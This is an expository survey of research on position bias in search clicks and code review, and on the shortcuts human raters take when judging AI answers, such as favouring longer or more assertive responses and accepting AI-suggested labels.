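In the two orders combined, students who clicked only one of the two results chose the better one 34 times out of 36 when it came first and 9 times out of 24 when it came second. Joachims and colleagues called this preference for the higher result "trust bias".

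Their test does not fully rule out the simpler explanation. In the first phase, students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. If the same was true here, about 9 of the 15 clicks on the worse first result came after a look at both. The better second result also got 9 clicks. An equal split between a worse and a better result still shows a preference for the top position, but a smaller one than the raw counts suggest. The judges also disagreed on 17.5% of the pairs they ranked in this phase, so some students who clicked on the first result may have thought it was the better one.

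### A click as the product of two probabilities

Search engineers express the distinction between looking and choosing in the examination hypothesis:

P(click) = P(the item is examined) × P(it appeals once examined)

The simplest model of search clicks assumes that the chance of a searcher examining a result depends only on its position, and that the chance of clicking it once examined depends only on the item and the search. *Measurement and Applications of Position Bias in a Marketplace Search Engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) calls this the position-based model. If 80% of people examine the top position and 20% examine the sixth, a result that appeals to half of those who see it gets clicks from 40% of searchers at the top and 10% in sixth place, even though its quality is the same.

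The formula has the same structure as the catch rate, with examination in place of inspection and appeal in place of detection.

The simple version can't describe trust bias, which makes the same result more appealing when it is at the top. It also leaves out the influence of neighbouring results, which affected students' standards on the reversed pages. Demsyn-Jones found signs of a further position effect at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for hiring plumbers, cleaners and other professionals. Even when customers had scrolled past at least ten professionals, contact rates fell faster with position than the company's estimates of the professionals' quality did. Trust could explain this, but so could quick scrolling, because customers may not read every listing that appears on their screen.

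### The cascade model

The cascade model that Nick Craswell and colleagues presented in 2008 offers an explanation for why fewer people examine lower positions, which the position-based model does not. In the cascade model, a searcher reads down the list one item at a time and stops at the first satisfactory one, as in Simon's satisficing.

If item i satisfies a share sᵢ of the people who read it, the rest move on to the next item. To reach item k, a searcher must have found every earlier item unsatisfactory, so

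P(reaching item k) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ₋₁)

The share of all searchers who choose item k is this probability multiplied by sₖ. If every item satisfies 30% of its readers, the results are:

| Position | Searchers who reach it | Searchers who choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 70% | 21% |
| 3 | 49% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 34.3% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.2% |

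The first item gets about four times as many clicks as the fifth, even though the two are equally good and nobody trusts the ranking. How many people see an item also depends on the items above it. If the first item satisfied 60% of its readers and each of the others still satisfied 30%, only 14% of searchers would reach the fifth.

Similar arithmetic applies whenever some people stop after each item in a list, whatever their reason. If 30% of the remaining code reviewers stopped after each file in a change, only 24% would open the fifth, however serious its bugs were.

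### Where the cascade fails

The cascade model is too simple for real searches. In the model, a searcher makes at most one choice, but in a notable minority of Thumbtack searches, customers contact several professionals. Searchers in the model also keep reading until they choose something or reach the end of the list, but some customers contact nobody and leave part of the list unread.

The model also implies that the chosen item is always the last one the searcher examined. Customers who scroll a long way should therefore mostly choose professionals low on the list, but Demsyn-Jones found that they still mainly contacted those near the top. Some customers scroll back up. When customers contacted exactly two professionals from the same list, they contacted the lower-ranked one first about 30% of the time. The eye-tracking results also contradict the model, since students often looked below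 the result they clicked on and skipped some of those above it.

Two later models deal with several of these problems. In the user browsing model, which Georges Dupret and Benjamin Piwowarski published in 2008, searchers can skip results and click on more than one. Their chance of examining a result depends on its position and on how far it is from their last click. For example, 60% of searchers might examine the fifth result if they last clicked on the fourth, but only 20% if they last clicked on the first. A long run of unappealing results therefore makes searchers more likely to stop.

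The dynamic Bayesian network model, which Olivier Chapelle and Ya Zhang published in 2009, uses separate probabilities for being attracted by a listing and being satisfied by the page it links to. Suppose half of the people who read a listing click on it and 60% of those are satisfied. Then 30% of the people who reach each result stop there, as in the earlier example, and 24% of searchers reach the fifth. But dissatisfied people return to the list and can click again, so the average searcher makes 1.6 clicks on a page of ten results. The model can also include people who give up. If 10% of those still unsatisfied leave after each result, the share who reach the fifth falls to 16%.

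In both models, searchers still move only down the page, so neither can fully explain Thumbtack's data. Demsyn-Jones chose the position-based model instead, partly because it requires no assumption about the order in which people read.

### Learning from clicks despite position

Search companies want to use clicks to learn which results people prefer, but raw click counts mostly favor results already at the top. If a company trains its ranking system on these counts, the system will keep the same results at the top, and good results lower down will have little chance to rise.

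Joachims and colleagues proposed treating clicks as comparisons. If a searcher clicks on the third result and not the second, she probably saw the second and liked it less. The resulting preferences are much like the labels that raters produce when they compare AI answers. In the first phase of the experiment, 80.8% of these preferences agreed with the judges, who agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Agreement was about as high when the researchers swapped the top results (79.6%) or reversed the page (83.0%). But most clicks go to the top result, and those give no comparison under this rule because there is no higher result to skip.

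In Radlinski and Joachims's simulations, a ranking system trained on a broader set of such comparisons still improved when searchers strongly favoured high positions and mostly looked at only the top few results.

Another approach is to estimate how much position matters and correct for it. A good search engine puts better results higher, so differences in click rates reflect quality as well as position. Shuffling the results gives every position the same average quality, so any difference in clicks comes from position. But a complete shuffle gives users poor results, and they may notice and begin to read differently, as the students with reversed pages did.

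Thumbtack therefore swapped only one pair of professionals at a time, in up to half of its searches. It rotated among 11 pairs of positions, most of them adjacent. The experiment reduced the share of visitors who contacted anyone by an estimated 0.47%, which could be due to chance.

An invented example with two plumbers shows how the calculation works:

| | Contact rate in 1st place | Contact rate in 2nd place |
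|---|---|---|
| Plumber A, normally 1st | 12% | 6% |
| Plumber B, normally 2nd | 8% | 4% |

Each plumber gets half as many contacts in second place. Averaging over the two gives the same answer:

examination in 2nd place relative to 1st = (6% + 4%) / (12% + 8%) = 0.5

Without the exchange, the company would see only A's 12% and B's 4%. It would mistake part of A's better quality for an effect of position and conclude that second place gets a third as much attention as first. Thumbtack had made this kind of error in its earlier estimates from unshuffled results, which exaggerated the position effect and gave too much credit to professionals low on the list.

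To compare positions further apart, Thumbtack multiplied the ratios between neighboring positions. If second place gets 0.5 times as much attention as first, and third gets 0.8 times as much as second, then third gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as much as first.

The company can then divide each click by the probability that searchers look at its position, relative to first place. This method is called inverse propensity scoring. Suppose one result gets 100 clicks in first place and another gets 40 in fifth place, over the same number of searches. If fifth place gets a quarter as much attention, each click there counts as four, and the second result scores 160 to the first's 100. Errors in the estimate can reverse the ranking. If fifth place really gets half as much attention, the second result should score only 80. Very low probabilities also make the scores erratic, because at 0.02 a single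 click counts as 50.

Thumbtack tested two new ranking systems on live traffic. The first used corrected contact histories to describe each professional, and it raised the share of visitors who contacted somebody by 1.6%. The second also added inverse weights to the training and raised the share by a further 0.7%, though that gain is statistically less certain. Both systems included other new features, so Demsyn-Jones could not attribute the whole improvement to the corrections.

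Swapping results between positions measures the total effect of position, including trust. If trust makes every result in first place more persuasive by the same percentage, the weights correct for both trust and attention. They don't work properly if trust mainly helps weak results. In either case, the relative examination probability is an unreliable estimate of how much people read, because contacts could fall from one position to the next because people look less, trust less or both.

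### Stopping as a rational choice

The models so far describe where people stop, but not whether they should stop there. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a searcher who weighs the effort of another look against its expected benefit, as in economic theories of search. The searcher knows that the ranking is informative but imperfect, and doesn't know how good the page is overall. Each result the searcher reads is therefore both a possible choice and a clue to the quality of the rest.

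She stops when

M − m ≥ α + κ

Here M is the value of her best option so far, which may be to leave the page and try something else. Her current estimate of the page's average relevance is m, and α is the amount by which the next position should beat that average. The margin κ allows for the chance that the next result is unusually good. It shrinks as she learns more about the page and is smaller when checking another result takes more effort. Ma calls the difference M − m the searcher's lead.

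Suppose a searcher expects the results on a page to have an average relevance of 50 and the first result to have a relevance of 60. Leaving the page is worth 50 to her. If the first result is more or less relevant than she expected, she adjusts her estimate of the average by half the difference. After reading it, she needs a lead of 20 to stop.

| Relevance of the first result | New estimate of the page average | Best option so far | Lead | Decision |
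|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65 | 90 | 25 | Stop and take it |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 10 | Read the second result |
| 10 | 25 | 50 | 25 | Stop and leave the page |

The search ends after an excellent result or a terrible one but continues after a middling one. In the cascade model, by contrast, a better result can only make stopping more likely. Ma also describes a searcher who would stop after the first result regardless of its quality. In this example, that happens if the lead she needs is 5 or less, perhaps because reading takes more effort. People who stop for any of these three reasons leave the same record of one result read, so reading depth alone can't show whether someone was satisfied, disappointed or never planned to read on. A purchase or booking would help distinguish them.

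In Ma's model, concentrating on the top of a list is not necessarily a bias. Ma proves that if the ranking is informative and every result takes the same effort to check, reading in order is at least as good as any other route. The model also assumes that each check fully reveals how relevant a result is. In practice, people skip results and scroll back partly because checks differ in how much effort they take and how much they reveal. A title may be enough to dismiss one result, while another has to be opened.

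The theory also predicts that a better ranking will make people read less of the list. They are then less likely to discover that a low-ranked result deserved a higher place, and the search engine collects less evidence about low-ranked results. Reviewers whose software puts the most suspicious AI outputs first could face the same problem. The better the sorting usually is, the less reason they have to open the outputs at the bottom, where they would find the errors the software missed.

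Ma tested the approach in simulations and on public search logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Earlier work on those logs had found that standard corrections for position did not consistently bring rankings closer to expert judgements. Ma's system, trained on how far down the list people stopped, produced rankings that agreed with the experts more closely than those of comparable systems trained on clicks. This is good evidence that stopping points contain information about relevance, even in searches where nobody clicks. It is weaker evidence that searchers weigh effort against benefit as the theory describes, because people who stop out of habit when a result looks good or a page looks hopeless would leave similar records.

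## Which parts of AI answers and code changes reviewers read

Web searchers have a good reason to start at the top of the page, because search engines are designed to put the best results first. GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, instead lists changed files alphabetically by default, regardless of how likely each one is to contain a bug. If code reviewers still pay less attention to later files, the reason can't be that they trust the ranking.

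### Comments on earlier and later files

A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that other developers can read and comment on before they are added to a program. For *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Reviewers had commented on 26,685 of them. The researchers focused on requests with two to ten files, ignored comments by bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion.

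Files listed earlier drew more comments. The rank correlation between a file's position and its number of comments was −0.203, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 that later files always got fewer comments. It was −0.152 when the researchers looked only at the code as first submitted. Part of the pattern comes from test files, which programmers write to check that the rest of the code works. These tend to come late in alphabetical order and get fewer comments wherever they appear.

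Files that came later in the order were less likely to get comments, even after the researchers accounted for test files, the number of changed lines and the number of people commenting. Their estimates imply that the last of five files had about 24% lower odds of getting any comment than the first. Being a test file had a larger effect, cutting the odds roughly in half.

Comment counts are an indirect measure of attention. A reviewer who sees the same problem in several files may mention it only in the first, and Fregnan and colleagues found comments like this in 8 of the 100 pull requests they inspected. A reviewer may also read a file carefully and have nothing to say about it.

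*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found a weaker correlation of −0.121 in 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a commercial programming tool. The average review covered about 15 changed files, and reviewers commented on fewer than two of them.

Reviewers often comment on files out of the listed order. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) examined the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests in *Not One to Rule Them All*. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back up the file list at least once to comment on an earlier file. Some of these reviewers seem to have followed a plan. About a fifth of the out-of-order reviews went from the file with the largest change to the file with the smallest. Where the request included both tests and other code, 29% of the out-of-order reviews covered the tests first. The order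 came closer to alphabetical as reviewers commented on more files, which suggests that they fell back on the default order in larger reviews.

Out-of-order reviews also included comments on a larger share of the files. This may be because reviewers who comment on more files have more chances to go back up the list, rather than because choosing their own order makes them more thorough.

### An experiment with two planted bugs

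Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position affects which bugs people catch. They asked 106 developers to review a change to five short Java files, without telling them that the first and last files each contained a planted error. They randomly assigned each developer to one of two versions, which had the two faulty files in swapped positions, and renamed the files so that both versions were in alphabetical order.

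One bug was in the code for customer discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. The other bug was in a list of shipping rates by country. A missing "break" instruction made the program apply the default rate as well as the UK rate, which doubled the charge.

| Bug | Developers who found it in the first file | Developers who found it in the last file |
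|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount error were 34 to 22 when it came first and 18 to 32 when it came last, which is 64% lower. For the missing break, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Developers had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1 minutes. Six minutes is long enough to read about 45 lines of code, so the bug in the last file was probably on screen for many of the developers who missed it. But screen time doesn't show whether they read the faulty line, so the experiment doesn't establish whether fewer developers read that line when it was in the last file or whether those who read it were less likely to notice the bug.

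The researchers had excluded people who finished in under ten minutes without leaving a remark, so the position effect appeared among developers who had made at least some effort. When asked afterwards, 73% said position had not affected whether they found the discount error, and 76% said the same of the missing break.

### Why the two bugs differed

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the discount error took more mental effort to find than the missing break statement. A reviewer had to read the documentation, work out what the code did and notice that the two disagreed. One developer who missed the error admitted not reading the documentation carefully and said that nothing in the code looked obviously wrong. A missing break statement is a familiar pattern that a programmer can spot without understanding the rest of the file. One developer who found it makes a habit of looking for break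 statements because of past mistakes.

This explanation fits the cost-benefit account of checking. If people become less willing or able to put in effort towards the end of a review, they should drop the most demanding checks first. But the researchers didn't measure effort, and two bugs are too few to test the idea. The discount error and the missing break also differ in how common they are and how much a reviewer has to read to find them.

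The difference between the two bugs may be due to chance. The results for the missing break are compatible with anything from about 68% lower odds of being found in the last file to 49% higher odds, a range that includes the 64% reduction for the discount error. If position had the same effect on both bugs, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still appear about a quarter of the time.

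In the two versions combined, 50 developers found exactly one bug; 34 of them found the one in the first file and 16 the one in the last. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time. Overall, developers found 57% of the bugs in the first file and 40% of those in the last. This is good evidence that position matters in a review of five files, but only weak evidence that it matters more for some bugs than for others.

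That weakness also limits how well the experiment can test the examination hypothesis, which holds that position affects only whether people look. If so, moving a file from first to last should reduce the catch rate for every bug in it by the same proportion. The observed catch rate in the last file was 59% of the rate in the first for the discount error and 82% for the missing break, but with so few developers, the true proportions could be equal.

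### File order and later bug fixes

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked outside the laboratory for signs that reviewers miss more bugs in files that come later in a pull request. They analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If that change included a bug fix, they treated the earlier review as having missed a bug. They identified fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the developers' descriptions.

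By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in 30th position. The correlation was only 0.018. With 756,814 file records, even a tiny relationship is statistically significant, so significance is weak evidence of practical importance.

The percentages are high partly because the sample consists of files that somebody changed again soon afterwards. The later fix may also have dealt with an older bug or one that nobody could have seen during the review. Only the largest pull requests have a 30th file, so comparing first files with 30th files partly means comparing smaller requests with large ones. When Rahman and colleagues grouped files by relative position, they still found a link, but it was weak.

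The bug-fix rate varied more with the size of the pull request than with file position, and in an unexpected pattern. It was above 60% for requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten and above 59% for the largest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that medium-sized requests give reviewers enough context without overloading them. The dip might also reflect the kinds of projects or changes that involve about ten files. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it, both of which help predict bugs. The study is consistent with a small position effect, but it can't show that file order causes reviewers to miss bugs.

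Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having drawn a comment, after allowing for the size of the request, which is another reason not to treat comments as proof of a good review. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which are also more likely to break. Each additional file in a request lowered the odds of a comment on any one file by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Some of this drop must be harmless, because a large request may repeat the same trivial change in dozens of files.

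Developers in general seem more worried about file order than those in the experiment were. Rahman and colleagues report in *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) that 63.9% of 1,355 survey respondents were concerned or unsure about whether the default order makes them miss bugs. Some complained that it separates code from its tests. One reviewer described writing a comment and then reaching another file that made it irrelevant. File order can therefore affect how well reviewers understand a change, as well as how much attention they give each file.

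### Where people look in an AI answer

Readers usually need the beginning of an AI answer to understand the rest. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, read chatbot answers during 1,336 tasks. In each task, a worker chose a topic, asked at least three questions about it and either scored single answers or compared two side by side. The researchers recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking.

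On average, workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them. With long answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and read more slowly. Individual workers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and returned to earlier passages, and some barely read the answer at all.

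Readers may focus on the beginning of an answer for reasons other than carelessness, such as needing more time there to learn the subject and its vocabulary. The layout also contributed, because long answers didn't fit in the text box and workers had to scroll to see the rest. People in the early search experiments also looked much less at results below the edge of the screen.

Chang and colleagues' data have other limits:

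- Webcam tracking is imprecise, and the researchers accepted workers whose calibration reached 70% accuracy. This should be good enough to distinguish the top of a long answer from the bottom, but it is less reliable for individual words.
- Just 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, so the averages may mostly describe their habits.
- Workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on the questions and answers in each task. This prevented the fastest kind of clicking through, although 90 seconds isn't long for writing three questions and reading and rating the answers.
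- The researchers removed 24 of the original 83 workers after checking how much text they had viewed and the quality of their summaries. People who hardly read are therefore probably more common among unscreened raters than in the final data.

Workers also tended to prefer answers they had read further into. They may have kept reading because they liked the answer, or they may have rejected an answer because they stopped before its best part. The recordings don't show which explanation is right. In the second case, preference labels would partly depend on where workers stopped reading.

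The laboratory eye-tracking study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took more precise measurements but used much shorter texts, of about 58 words each. On average, participants' eyes did not stop on 51% of the words. Practised readers skip many short or predictable words and can take in some words without looking straight at them, so this doesn't mean participants left half the text unread. The figure is an average over whole answers, so it doesn't show whether people skipped more words near the end.

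Chang and colleagues report that people tend to spend more time on answers they like, whereas Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found in a laboratory study that people spent more time per word on rejected answers. Both can be true because the preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer, so a reader could spend less time on each word of a preferred answer and still spend more time on it overall. The laboratory study also took its "preferred" and "rejected" labels from the original dataset, and its participants may not always have agreed with them.

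Neither study planted errors in the answers, so they can't show whether people miss more errors near the end. A direct test would put the same error near the beginning for some readers and near the end for others, as Fregnan and colleagues did by changing the order of files. The text would need careful design, because moving a claim can also change how easy it is to understand.

### Left and right in side-by-side ratings

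When two answers are shown side by side, their position seems to affect how people read them. Chang and colleagues found that workers read the left answer faster than the right one. They concentrated on the opening words of the right answer but looked more at the lines just below the opening of the left answer. This difference doesn't show that raters prefer one side.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a collection of human ratings, reports that raters favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. According to the paper, the answer that raters read later may have made a stronger impression, or better models may have produced more of the second answers, in which case raters were responding to quality rather than order.

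Showing the same pair in both orders removes this uncertainty. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a test in which people judged 15 pairs of AI answers in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. The human verdicts were over 90% consistent on average, so order could have decided fewer than one in ten. Some of the inconsistent verdicts were probably close calls that would have changed even without the swap.

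The left-right effect looks small compared with the position effects in web search. Raters have only two answers to read, both are in view, and the task is to compare them. If software randomises the order, a small preference for one side adds noise to the labels without consistently helping one model. But if a developer always puts the new model's answer on the right, even a five-point gap could make the new model look better than it is.

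### What carries over from search

Searchers and reviewers both tend to give less attention to material further down, but the effect sizes differ too much for estimates from search to apply to review. Students in the early search experiments seldom looked at the fifth result before clicking on the first. In the code experiment, the fifth file was on screen for an average of six minutes. Code reviewers know they are responsible for the whole change, while searchers can leave as soon as they have what they need.

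Stopping early also costs a reviewer more, because a searcher needs one good result while a reviewer needs to find every fault. Even if searchers and reviewers read in exactly the same way, the reviewers would miss more of what they were looking for. In this invented example, attention falls steadily over five positions:

| Position | Share of people who examine it | Chance that the best search result is here | Chance that the bug is here |
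|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 60% | 5% | 20% |

Searchers would see the best result 90% of the time, but reviewers would look at the faulty file only 80% of the time. Because search results are ranked, searchers mostly skip ones that are unlikely to be the best. Reviewers see files in alphabetical order, which doesn't reflect how likely each is to be faulty. Listing the riskiest files first would help, if the software could identify them.

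The cascade model, in which each satisfactory result makes some searchers stop, also fits review poorly, because finding one bug is no reason to think the rest of the code is sound. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, there was no sign that finding one bug made developers stop looking. Half of those who found the discount error also found the missing break, compared with 44% of those who missed the discount error.

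Some oversight tasks resemble a search for errors. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to reject a piece of work can stop at the first serious error. A rater who sees an obvious falsehood in one of two answers may choose the other without finishing either. That can be a sensible way to choose, but the label isn't evidence that the chosen answer is free of errors.

AI answers differ from both search results and lists of files. A chatbot may put its main conclusion first, so someone who reads only the opening may still check the most important claim. But the paragraphs are not ordered by reliability. A wrong dose or a misquoted source can be anywhere in the answer, and in a long answer the reader may have to scroll to see it.

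## Shortcuts people take when rating AI answers

A rater can scroll to the end of an AI answer without doing most of the work of judging it. She might give it a high score because it is long, or because she gave the last four answers the same score. Survey researchers know this behaviour well, because people are usually paid the same for filling in a questionnaire however much thought they put in.

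### Satisficing in surveys

The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea of satisficing to questionnaires in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures in surveys* (1991). In his account, answering a question properly takes four steps. The respondent works out what the question means, searches her memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgement and chooses the response option that fits it.

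Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps but does some of them carelessly, perhaps recalling one or two facts and choosing the first option that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgement and picks an answer that will look sensible.

A rater of AI answers finds most of the relevant information on the screen or in outside sources, so her second step is to read the answer and check its claims. Weak satisficing would mean skimming the answer and missing the paragraph with the error. With strong satisficing, she would check almost nothing.

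Krosnick named three causes of such shortcuts: the difficulty of the task, the respondent's ability and her motivation. He expected them to interact, with difficulty having the largest effect when ability and motivation are both low. Rating AI answers gets harder as they become longer and more technical. Ability includes knowledge of the subject, and motivation may depend on pay, interest and whether the rater thinks anyone will use her scores.

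### How the shortcuts appear in ratings

Most of the shortcuts that survey researchers look for have an equivalent in rating tasks. Krosnick's list includes giving everything the same rating, agreeing with whatever a question asserts, and taking the first acceptable option. *Satisficing in Surveys*, a guide from the online survey tool 1KA, adds choosing the middle value.

| Habit | Example in a rating task | Good reason for the same response |
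|---|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 4 out of 5 for every answer on a page | The answers are about equally good |
| Middle option | 50 on a 100-point slider, or a tie | The answer is average, or the pair is close |
| First acceptable option | Choosing the first answer after barely reading the second | The first answer is better |
| Agreement | Confirming a label that the software suggests | The label is right |
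| Surface cue | Choosing the longer or more confident answer | The longer answer contains more useful detail |

Each habit has an innocent explanation, so a run of labels is more informative than a single one. If a careful rater gives half of all answers a 4 out of 5, the chance that a particular ten answers in a row all get a 4 is about 1 in 1,000.

Raters comparing two answers show little sign of simply taking the first acceptable one. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, the second answer scored about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no clear difference between reading and listening. But raters had to score both answers, which made it hard to stop after the first. Raters who only have to pick the better answer have more opportunity to stop early.

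### Length, formatting and tone

Length is a convenient cue because a rater can see it without reading anything, and it is often a reasonable one. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and a rater who spends five minutes reading picks the better answer 80% of the time. If she simply chose the longer answer, she would be right 70% of the time and spend only two seconds on each pair. The shortcut fails when a short, accurate answer is paired with a long, poor one.

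Broukhim and colleagues' comparison of text and speech offers a partial test of whether skimming explains why people prefer longer answers. Readers could skim, while listeners had to play each answer to the end before they could replay it or skip around. Length still mattered to listeners, which suggests that skimming is not the whole explanation. The estimated effect was only about 28% smaller for them than for readers, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. The remaining effect may arise because longer answers contain more or because length itself impresses people.

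Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers. This happened even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, so their added confidence is harder to defend as a reward for useful detail.

Formatting seems to matter less than length. In 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots, analysed how style affected votes. Length had by far the largest effect, while headings, lists and bold text had small ones. Adjusting for style moved some models noticeably up or down the ranking. However, the votes came from ordinary use, not a controlled experiment, so models that write long, well-organised answers may also be better in ways that the adjustment missed.

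Tone can affect whether raters notice errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark faults in the answers. Even though they were looking for errors, the workers were less likely to identify factual errors in assertive answers. A confident sentence may seem less likely to be wrong, which gives a rater less reason to check it.

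### When lawyers judged pairs with the lengths reversed

Experts might rely less on such cues. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience to judge AI drafts for 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. A language model wrote the drafts at three intended quality levels ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"), which differed in depth, precision and four other qualities. The lawyers scored each draft against a rubric (a list of criteria) for some tasks and compared the drafts in pairs for others.

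When the lawyers compared two drafts directly, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of pairs, whereas their rubric scores put it ahead in only 54.2%. A comparison also took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. But "excellent" drafts were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones, and the better draft was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer draft without reading either one would have beaten every method in the study.

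The lawyers didn't do that every time, or they would have scored 99.3% too. To measure how much length had influenced them, Yang and colleagues had 12 of them judge 300 of their pairs again. The "excellent" draft stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent draft had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 900, the rewritten draft would have about 2,100.

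| Pair | Judgements | "Excellent" draft preferred when longer | "Excellent" draft preferred when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, although with so few lawyers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 41. Yang and colleagues used a simple model to split the original preference into a part due to length, L, and a part due to everything else, Q. It assumes that being longer helps the "excellent" draft as much as being shorter hurts it:

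preference when longer = 50% + Q + L

preference when shorter = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives an L of 13.3 points and a Q of 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original lead over chance (plausible range roughly 44% to 94%). The lawyers would produce the same results if they went by length alone in about 27% of judgements and chose the "excellent" draft 60% of the time in the rest.

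Yang and colleagues warn that this is an imperfect measure of bias. An "intermediate" draft has more than twice the space, so it may cover points the original left out, and a lawyer who prefers it may be right. A stricter test would add words without adding content. The lawyers' reactions also didn't grow steadily with the difference in length. In the original pairs, they preferred the better draft 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may have noticed only which draft was longer, or tired of the longest ones.

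The rubric scores hardly favoured the better draft, which was nearly always the longer one, so they hardly favoured length either. This may be because the criteria kept the lawyers' attention on substance. But the drafts got equal points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, so the rubrics may have been too coarse to register the differences.

Each lawyer compared the same three drafts in all possible pairs, so the later comparisons needed less reading, which may partly explain the short comparison times. Yang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer draft.

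### Labels that an AI has already filled in

Software can save raters work by suggesting a label for them to confirm or correct, but this makes agreement the easiest response. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how 2,784 crowd workers in the United States handled such suggestions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, modelling the errors on those that language models make.

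They randomly varied three conditions:

- Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to mark it as wrong.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. They called accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection and rejecting a correct one overcorrection.

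Workers who had to type in the right figure when they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer correct ones. The extra typing seems to have made them more lenient. Similarly, survey respondents learn to say "no" when a "yes" leads to follow-up questions.

Having to type corrections didn't make workers less accurate overall. They handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for workers who only had to mark errors, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and time on the task. The typing may have discouraged careless rejections as well as justified ones, since a worker who has to find the right figure may discover that the suggestion was correct. The two kinds of mistake may matter differently for training data, though, because an overcorrection introduces a new error, while an undercorrection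 leaves the AI's error in place and records it as approved by a person.

The bonus had no clear effect. One worker in ten won £0.75, an average of 7.5 pence per person, and many may have thought they had no chance. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a bonus did reduce overreliance, participants earned money for every correct answer.

Ability may also have limited what a bonus could achieve, since a worker who tries hard but doesn't understand a definition leaves the same wrong label as one who never read it. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. On one table, where the suggestion was correct but recognising this took specialist knowledge, only 21% got it right.

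Whether the first three suggestions were good or bad made no clear difference to how workers judged the rest. The task had only ten tables, so this doesn't rule out that workers' trust could grow over hundreds of accurate suggestions.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, which suggests an ordinary pool of crowd workers may tend to accept AI suggestions.

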